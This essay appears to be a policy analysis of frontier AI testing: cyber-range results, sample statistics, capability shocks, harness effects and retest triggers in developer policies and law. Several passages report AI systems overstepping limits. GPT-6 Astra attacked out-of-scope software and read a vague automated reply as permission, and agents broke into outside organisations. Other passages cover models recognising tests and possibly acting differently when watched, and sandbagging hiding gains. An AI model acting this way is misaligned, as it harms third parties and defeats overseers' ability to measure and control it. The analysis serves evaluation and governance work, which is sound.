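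The testers did not have a solution to Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone leaked a solution. But if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the task was hard or impossible.

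The model may also detect that it is being tested. AISI once ran an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform and took some precautions to hide where the agent was running, but the agent still identified AISI by name. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, keeping the test secret from its developer will not prevent that.

### Attacks that nobody requested

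On 28 September 2026, AISI published the results of a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. AISI ran the test in a simulation before the model's public release, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

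Unclear instructions probably don't explain all of this. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and the model still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

It is harder to judge whether the model had permission. GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. The older models attacked less, though they never asked first. An agent that takes "use your judgement" as permission to attack a stranger's software is dangerous even if the testers authorised those attacks by accident, because people also give agents vague replies in ordinary work.

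OpenAI's own tests had ranked the models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions in tests of browsing and office work.

Both sets of results could be right, because they come from different situations. A model may respect the boundaries of most tasks and cross them in a kind of situation its developer did not test. Ability could also explain part of the difference, because AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and a weaker model might have started some that it could not finish. But ability can't explain all of it, since AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, including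 steps short of a complete attack.

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might attack more freely than it would outside one, or it might behave unusually well because it suspects a test. The test does establish that Astra will sometimes attack outsiders under conditions that a developer could plausibly create by accident. The 29.2% figure is not the rate at which it does so in normal use, where OpenAI's classifiers are on and most tasks have nothing to do with hacking.

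### What ten runs can show

Mythos Preview went from 3 completions in 10 to 6 in 10, which looks like a big improvement. To check how easily luck could produce it, suppose that both versions were equally good and that every run was independent of the others. There were nine completions in 20 runs. If chance alone distributed those nine between two groups of ten, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. (Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test, and the result a two-sided p-value of 0.37.)

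So these runs alone are weak evidence about whether the newer checkpoint was better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had not, and this is separate evidence that it improved.

The table gives the range of true success rates that fit each result at the usual 95% confidence level.

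| Model and range | Completed runs | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, first test | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A small number of runs can still support some conclusions. One complete takeover proves that a model can do it, and a model that succeeded only half the time would be very unlikely to succeed in 12 runs out of 12.

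Showing that something rarely happens is much harder. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 26%, ten runs will all be clean about 5% of the time. Ten clean runs therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 26% on p, so a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs could pass a ten-run test. It takes 59 clean runs to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. A developer that made the 5% promise above would need at least 59 runs to support it, and more if any of them failed.

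Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high for a model that millions of people use. If an agent did something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, 59 test runs would almost certainly include no incidents, but a million tasks would produce about a hundred.

The difference between Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% is probably too large to be due to chance, though this depends on how many runs AISI did. If it did 48 runs per model, which is consistent with both percentages, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

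All of these calculations assume independent runs and apply only to the scenario tested. The faulty router in Zero Energy was there in every run, so more runs would not have averaged out the mistake. Fifty-nine runs of one scenario are good evidence about that scenario, but for evidence about hacking in general, testers would do better to spread the runs over many networks, even if they learnt less about each.

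Testers also shouldn't stop testing as soon as they like the result, because a lucky streak will then look like a finding. AISI has released a tool that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops when the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Working back from a harm

A reverse stress test of an AI model could start by assuming that attackers have used the model to shut down a hospital network's patient records for a week. The table lists what would have to go wrong for this to happen, and the existing evidence on each condition.

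| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The attackers get a model whose safeguards don't stop them | GAO got past four chatbots' safeguards, though for other kinds of attack; anyone can strip an open-weight model |
| They get into the hospital's network | Little from Zero Energy, where the models started with more internal access than AISI intended |
| The model takes over the network | GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 12 of 12 runs on a small simulated network |
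| The hospital doesn't notice, or reacts too slowly | None from Zero Energy, which had no security team |
| The hospital can't restore its records within a week | None from any test of a model; the hospital would have to rehearse it |

The harm happens only if all five conditions hold, so testers can look for the one that would be easiest to prevent. Here the model may already be capable enough, so testing its ability again would add little. Testers would learn more by putting a security team on the range and measuring how quickly it notices the attack, or by having the hospital restore its records from backups.

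The answer will change as models spread. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, according to Diario TI. After that, the attackers would no longer need to get past a developer's safeguards, and the hospital would have at most four protections left. Haigh also thinks defenders could detect attacks like these, but detection helps only if they react in time.

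The miss rates of two protections can be multiplied together only if the protections fail independently. If a classifier misses 1 attack in 100 and the developer's monitoring misses 1 in 20, then only 1 in 2,000 should get past both, provided their failures are independent. But if both rely on the same model to recognise an attack, one trick may defeat them both, and the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. A reverse stress test should therefore look for single faults that would disable several protections at once.

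The same harm could occur without an attacker if an agent doing legitimate work for the hospital did something nobody had asked for. In that case, controlling who has access to the model wouldn't help. The hospital would depend on isolating the agent and monitoring its actions, and AISI warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

Whether anyone can undo the harm matters a great deal. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, break down the expected harm from an AI agent into the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far it spreads. They argue that no amount of detection or recovery can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that nobody can review an irreversible action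 in time to stop it, which is true of only some actions. In the hospital example, backups help because they can restore the records. If the attackers published the records instead, backups would be useless, and detection would help only if someone cut the connection before the files got out.

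## What a capability shock is and how to tell one from the trend

A capability shock is a rise in what AI can do that is larger or earlier than the tests and safeguards in place allowed for. For example, a hospital that rehearses a cyberattack this year has to guess how good the attackers' model will be next year. If the model turns out to be much better than expected, the hospital has prepared for the wrong attack.

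Whether an improvement counts as a shock depends on what people expected. A huge improvement is not a shock if everyone had prepared for it, but a modest one can be a shock to an institution that assumed AI would not improve.

### Jumps and faster trends

The simplest expectation is steady exponential growth:

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here C₀ is today's ability, t is the number of months from now, and d is the doubling time. A shock multiplies the whole curve by a factor J from the moment it happens:

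C(t) = J · C₀ · 2^(t/d)

If J is 1, nothing unexpected has happened. A larger J means that d × log₂ J months of expected progress arrived at once.

Suppose that in January the best model can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, and a developer expects that task length to double every eight months. The developer then expects two-hour tasks by September, but a new model can reliably do eight-hour tasks. J, the ratio of actual to expected task length, is 4. That is two extra doublings, so the model is 16 months ahead of the trend.

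The September result could be a one-off jump, after which growth returns to its old pace, or a point on a faster trend that nobody had noticed. The table shows how much the difference matters.

| | January | September | Following May |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer expected | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| One-off jump, then the old pace | 1 hour | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Faster trend throughout | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |

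If the developer has promised stronger safeguards once its models reach 40 hours, it has about 19 months from September to build them after a one-off jump, but only about six on the faster trend. The September result fits both equally well, so the developer has to either wait for later models to learn which one happened or plan for six months.

A developer can also face a shock without any jump in capability if it underestimates how fast ability doubles. If it assumes a doubling time of eight months and the true figure is 4.7, ability grows 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Every new model would be on the true trend, but after a year ability would be about twice what the developer had planned for.

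The formula only works for a measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of a task. A test score can't rise above 100%, and a capability index has no natural zero, so going from 150 to 165 doesn't mean a model has become 10% more capable.

One way to choose between a jump and a faster trend is to fit both to older models and see which better predicts the newer ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this method to eight possible curves and four measures of ability. On three of the measures, the best fit had one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for the rest. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend, improving two to three times as fast as other models.

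Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, didn't speed up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures where progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, making it easier for developers to train models on these subjects. A shock in hacking ability may therefore not come with an equal one in, say, laboratory biology.

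### What can cause a jump

The models may improve, testers may get more out of the same models, or more people may gain access to them. All three can look the same to a victim, but they call for different responses.

A new training run is the most familiar cause of a capability shock. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier, on finding flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Astra therefore has no single J, because it succeeded more than four times as often as Sol on easy challenges but did no better on the most difficult ones.

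Capabilities can also jump when developers train an existing model further. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did better on both of AISI's simulated networks than the one AISI tested first, and AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new release. A rule that ties testing to product launches could therefore miss them.

Giving a model more computing power while it works can improve its performance without further training. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from a larger token budget. A test with a small, fixed budget will therefore underestimate new models by more than old ones, and can make progress look slower than it is for an attacker with a larger budget.

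Access to a capability can jump even when the best models haven't improved. When a developer releases open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can get the model's full ability that same day. If open-weight models trail the frontier by L months, the ability available to everyone is roughly C(t − L). For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability. It later tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, and found that the gap had narrowed.

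If the gap between frontier models and downloadable ones shrinks from eight months to four while ability doubles every 4.7 months, criminals can download models 1.8 times as capable as they otherwise could have. This happens even though nobody has trained a better frontier model.

Secrecy can produce the same effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a company improves its models steadily but releases only some of them, its customers and their attackers will see the progress as a series of jumps.

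### When a better harness looks like a better model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games in which the model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people.

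The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The two best scores used different reasoning settings, but this explains very little of the gap, since the scores were 62.7% and 98.6% when both harnesses used the maximum setting.

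Reasoning effort mattered a lot in the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% on the low setting. Astra scored 96.7% in the other harness even with reasoning effort set to none.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support its explanation.

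Comparing scores from different harnesses can make a jump look bigger than it was. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on the standard harness, 62.7%. That 55-point gain is still large for a model released about two months later, but the other 37 points of the widely reported 92-point gain came from the harness.

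ARC Prize now reports two scores, one for tracking the trend and one for what a model can do with its developer's own features. A harness improvement also applies to models already in use, so old test results can greatly understate what those models can do.

### Did spring 2026 bring a shock?

The claim that AI capabilities recently broke from their trend rests largely on results from hacking tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said in May that it was too early to tell whether these results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

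The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust, since leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. For software tasks in general, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, or 4 months with Mythos included.

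Measuring how far the two new models were above the trend is much harder. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. A model that completes every task could be slightly or enormously better than the tasks require, so the results give a lower limit for J but no useful upper limit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a less dramatic change. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At that rate, the best model in late April 2026 should have scored about 160. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with a 90% interval from about 159 to 165, so it may have been exactly on trend.

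In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to alarm over METR's time horizon for Mythos. He used the same index, in a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, to argue that Mythos was not far off trend either. He also objected that the headline time horizon requires success only half the time and covers only software tasks. He thinks much of the recent improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models.

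These findings are compatible. Hacking is a small part of general ability, and a model can leap ahead in it while its scores on dozens of other benchmarks rise at the usual rate. The index is also too imprecise to detect a small jump. Its interval extends three points either way, and three points is about two and a half months of progress.

The two measures also use different scales. Task length can double every few months while an index rises in a straight line, because each extra point may correspond to a constant percentage increase in task length. The index is already rising steeply. Epoch AI estimates that it rose more slowly before April 2024, by about eight points a year, so a model that fits the trend since 2024 can still surprise someone whose expectations date from 2023.

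Marcus's point about reliability is a good criticism of METR's headline figure, but it is weaker for hacking, because AISI used an 80% success rate and Mythos passed the longest tasks every time. His point about tools matters for forecasting, because adding a code interpreter may bring a large gain that can't be repeated. But it offers a hospital little reassurance, because an attacker would use the model and its tools together.

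Signs of a shock also appear outside the tests. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 severe software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos came out. Some of the increase may come from more people looking for vulnerabilities, so we can't use it to estimate J, but it does suggest that what happened in spring was more than a quirk of AISI's tasks.

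Spring 2026 was a shock for anyone who had planned on hacking ability doubling every eight months, partly because that estimate was already out of date before Mythos appeared. There is no good evidence of a comparable shock in general ability at that time.

Whether the trend then became steeper depends partly on which models one counts. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

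That is the best evidence so far for a faster trend, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR says one possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

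### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in capability well before Mythos. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. This was worrying for safety testing because a developer could find no dangerous ability in one model and still be unable to predict what the next size up would do.

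Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a test demands an exact answer, a sum with one wrong digit scores as low as a random guess. When they gave credit for nearly right answers, the sudden jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement.

The same thing can happen in a long cyberattack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as one of AISI's does, and a model must get every step right without retries, with the same chance of success at each step.

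| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A tester who records only complete attacks would see almost no successes until the model succeeded at each step about 90% of the time, after which the number of complete attacks would rise very steeply. Real attacks are less tidy because a model can often retry a step, but the general pattern is similar.

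This probably explains part of the result on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, goes further. Irregular tested the same two models on many challenges of varying difficulty and found a large improvement, but not a jump from constant failure to constant success.

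It was still a shock by the definition used here. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI, and that the models solved the range the first time AISI used it. Partial-credit scoring doesn't make the danger less real, since a company whose network falls to an attacker is not helped by knowing that the attacker's earlier model had completed most of the steps. Partial credit is useful because it can give testers a warning before the first complete attack.

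Later research suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that even with smoother scoring, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model became good enough at predicting text. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training weaker models on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict when the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

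ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example. Its scoring gives partial credit for inefficient play, but ARC Prize found that frontier models' performance is closer to binary. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to finish the games would still need many more moves than a person. With the better harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. So even a graded test may give little warning if the model lacks one idea that makes the rest of the task easy.

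## When a test must be run again

Test results go out of date, but nobody can repeat every test every day. Developers and lawmakers therefore set retest triggers, which are dates, events or measured changes that require a retest.

### Five triggers and what they miss

The simplest rule is to retest on fixed dates, such as every six months. A schedule can catch slow improvements, such as better prompts or a new trick spreading among attackers, because the developer doesn't have to notice a change before testing. But it won't catch a sudden change until the next test. If a model gets much better at hacking in February and the next test is in June, attackers may have four months to use that ability.

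A deadline can also make a test worse, because a hurried tester can overlook an ability that the model has. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, and the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a fair reason, but the change also doubled the time in which an improvement could go unnoticed.

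A developer can instead test again after a set increase in training computing power. It knows roughly how much a training run will use before the run starts, so it can plan the test ahead. Raw computing power is a poor guide because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Anthropic therefore used "effective compute", which counts both computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three times the computing power and three times the efficiency give a ninefold increase in effective compute.

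If effective compute grew ninefold every year, a developer that retested after each fourfold increase would do so about every 7.5 months. If progress became twice as fast, which Anthropic equates with 81-fold growth a year, it would retest every 3.8 months. A trigger based on effective compute therefore adapts to the pace of training, unlike a fixed date. But it misses improvements that need no training. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings in the harness.

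A measured gain in ability is closer to what testers care about. The developer often runs cheap automated tests and carries out a full assessment if scores rise enough. This can work quickly. In August 2026, internal tests of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra showed large advances in programming and hacking over a few days. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

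Quick tests only detect gains in the things they measure. A developer whose quick tests cover only programming could miss an improvement in biology. Refusals or sandbagging can also hide a gain.

A change to the harness or the safeguards is a reason to test again, because a result for the old version may not apply to the new one. But a developer only knows about its own changes, and a customer may build a better harness or attackers may share a new way past the classifier. Safeguards also change often. Anthropic planned in 2024 to update its classifiers regularly as it learned of new attacks, so running a full manual test after every update would mean testing continuously.

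Finally, an incident can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI restructured its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents that should be out of reach.

A retest prompted by an incident comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it won't happen if nobody notices the incident. Anthropic discovered that its models had entered three organisations' systems only when it reviewed old evaluation runs. An accident at one developer should therefore prompt the others to test for the same fault.

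A sensible rule would combine several of these triggers. Frequent cheap tests can catch a jump in capabilities between scheduled assessments, while the scheduled assessments take account of changes outside the company.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic used to decide when to repeat comprehensive testing based on both effective compute and elapsed time. Version 2.2 of its policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), required a preliminary assessment, followed by a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model tested comprehensively. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Anthropic counted months because it had no metric for how much those improvements added to a model's capabilities.

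Comparing each model with the last fully tested one is better than comparing it with the previous release, because small gains add up. Suppose a developer releases five updates, each 30% more capable than the one before, and treats 30% as too little to justify a retest. If it compares each update only with the previous one, it never retests, even though the fifth update is 3.7 times as capable as the last model it tested.

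Anthropic changed the system in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the company committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, reports that Anthropic's announcement gave this schedule but did not mention that the fourfold trigger was gone.

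The fourfold trigger mattered little while progress was slow, because the six-month limit would usually have come first. But at 81-fold growth a year, the trigger would have required a test after less than four months. The trigger Anthropic removed would therefore have been most useful if AI progress accelerated. The new schedule allows a report after three months but doesn't require one until six.

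Anthropic still requires Risk Reports in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. A revision in May refined how the company updates its account of a single model's risks between reports. A developer could write a report without running new tests, but it would struggle to describe current risks well from old results.

OpenAI ties retesting to changes rather than dates. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. The examples, as quoted by METR, include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and agents that greatly extend the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. An update to an existing model counts if it raises the model's abilities unexpectedly. So does a significant change in how people can use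 a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

This clause contains no date, so OpenAI may never have to retest a model it doesn't change. That is hard to reconcile with another passage, in which OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do because harnesses and techniques keep improving. If the bound becomes less informative over time, the passage of time should also trigger a retest.

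Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had been rewriting its safety framework since the breach. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a much earlier trigger. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. But a publicly released model has no further stage to pass, so something else must prompt its next test.

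Google DeepMind mainly uses measured gains to decide when to test a model again. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as METR quotes it, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model for its first external deployment. It assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It looks for such gains with automated benchmarks, which it may run, for example, when a training run ends. This requirement applies until the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

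Stopping at that point makes some sense for tests of ability, since attackers would usually prefer the newer model. It makes less sense for tests of safeguards, because attackers may choose the older model if it stays available and its classifiers are easier to beat.

Other developers have made different promises. METR's collection shows that Microsoft promised a quick assessment at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. *Silent Revision* records that Naver later replaced the performance criterion. Meta said only that it typically repeated evaluations as a model neared or completed training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that wording 0% for evaluation frequency because it set neither a fixed period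 nor an amount of computing between evaluations.

### What the law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest set of triggers for retesting. The Code is voluntary, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and that those who don't sign must show equivalent compliance in another way.

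Signatories to the Code promise to run light tests at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, the amount of computing used to train or run the model, or who has access to it. They must also take serious incidents into account. They must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. For their most capable models on the market, they must also generally send the EU AI Office an updated report, with a new full assessment, at least every six months.

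The six-month rule is valuable because the other triggers depend heavily on the developer. The developer selects its own trigger points, and if it rarely looks for new dangers, it will rarely have reasonable grounds to believe that one exists.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, ties its main reporting duty to releases. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer that changes only the harness or a classifier could argue that it has not modified the model.

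The law has a separate rule for models that a developer uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. The rule sets when summaries are due but doesn't by itself require a new test.

California also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This could turn a voluntary promise to retest every six months into a legal duty. But developers decide what to promise, so a company that sets no retesting interval has none to comply with.

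New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar approach. Developers must publish and implement frameworks that "describe in detail" how they will evaluate dangerous capabilities, according to Zhang and colleagues. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU Code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines are for reporting, so the authorities may learn of a failure long before anyone has tested whether it could happen again.

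Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An audit can be useful without any new test, for example if it shows that a developer ignored its own framework. But annual testing would be much too infrequent unless the models were far below the relevant thresholds.

### The longest safe interval

The safe interval between tests depends on how far a model is from a capability threshold and how fast it is improving. Let m be the safety margin, the factor by which measured ability can still grow before it reaches that threshold. A margin of 4 means that ability can quadruple. Let d be the doubling time in months, T the time between tests, and L the time from a test until stronger safeguards are working.

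In the worst case, ability keeps growing from one test to the next and throughout the delay that follows. Over those T + L months it grows by this factor:

2^((T + L)/d)

The model stays within the threshold if this factor is no greater than m. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the longest safe interval:

T ≤ d · log₂(m) − L

Suppose the margin is 4 and the delay is one month. If ability doubles every eight months, the developer can wait 15 months between tests. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the developer can wait only 8.4. AISI estimated these doubling times for hacking tasks in November 2025 and February 2026, respectively. A developer that scheduled its tests using the earlier estimate would have waited nearly twice as long between them as it should have.

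The table shows how much ability can grow before the developer acts, again with a delay of one month.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 months | 3.1 times | 6.8 times | 9.5 times |

With a doubling time of four months, annual testing allows eightfold growth between tests, or 9.5-fold with the month's delay. Testing every six months, with the same delay, allows about 3.4-fold growth, which is safe if the margin is 4 but not if it is 3.

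Each month cut from the delay between a bad result and working safeguards lets the developer wait one month longer between tests. A developer can shorten the delay by building safeguards before it needs them. If it starts building them only after a bad result and needs six months to finish, even constant testing won't be enough for a model whose margin is 2 and whose ability doubles every four months. The model will cross the threshold two months before the safeguards are ready.

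A sudden jump uses up part of the margin at once. If ability jumps by a factor J between tests, the formula becomes:

T ≤ d · log₂(m/J) − L

With a margin of 4, a doubling time of 4.7 months and a delay of one month, a twofold jump reduces the safe interval from 8.4 months to 3.7, and a threefold jump reduces it to about four weeks. A fourfold jump puts the model at the threshold immediately, and the formula gives a negative interval. No schedule can protect against a jump close to the size of the margin, so the developer needs a larger margin or safeguards that are already working.

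The formula is an illustration and isn't enough on its own to set a real deadline. Abilities may not grow smoothly, and they don't all grow together, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains on Irregular's hacking challenges showed. In assessing the risk that Anthropic's models pursue harmful goals, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

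The margin is even harder to estimate than the doubling time. Developers mostly describe thresholds in words, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, so there is no obvious way to tell whether a model is a factor of four below one. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer for scaling. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict such buffers.

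A developer that overestimates its margin can wait too long to retest. If it believes its margin is 4 but the true figure is 2, the safe interval at a 4.7-month doubling time is 3.7 months, not 8.4. When the margin is uncertain, the developer should plan for the low end of the range.

The formula also assumes that the developer can act on a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum lists whether a release can be reversed among the factors that affect when to test. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so the model's margin at release has to cover every later improvement in harnesses and fine-tuning.

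A developer that can't measure how close a model is to a threshold may decide to act before a test shows that the model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

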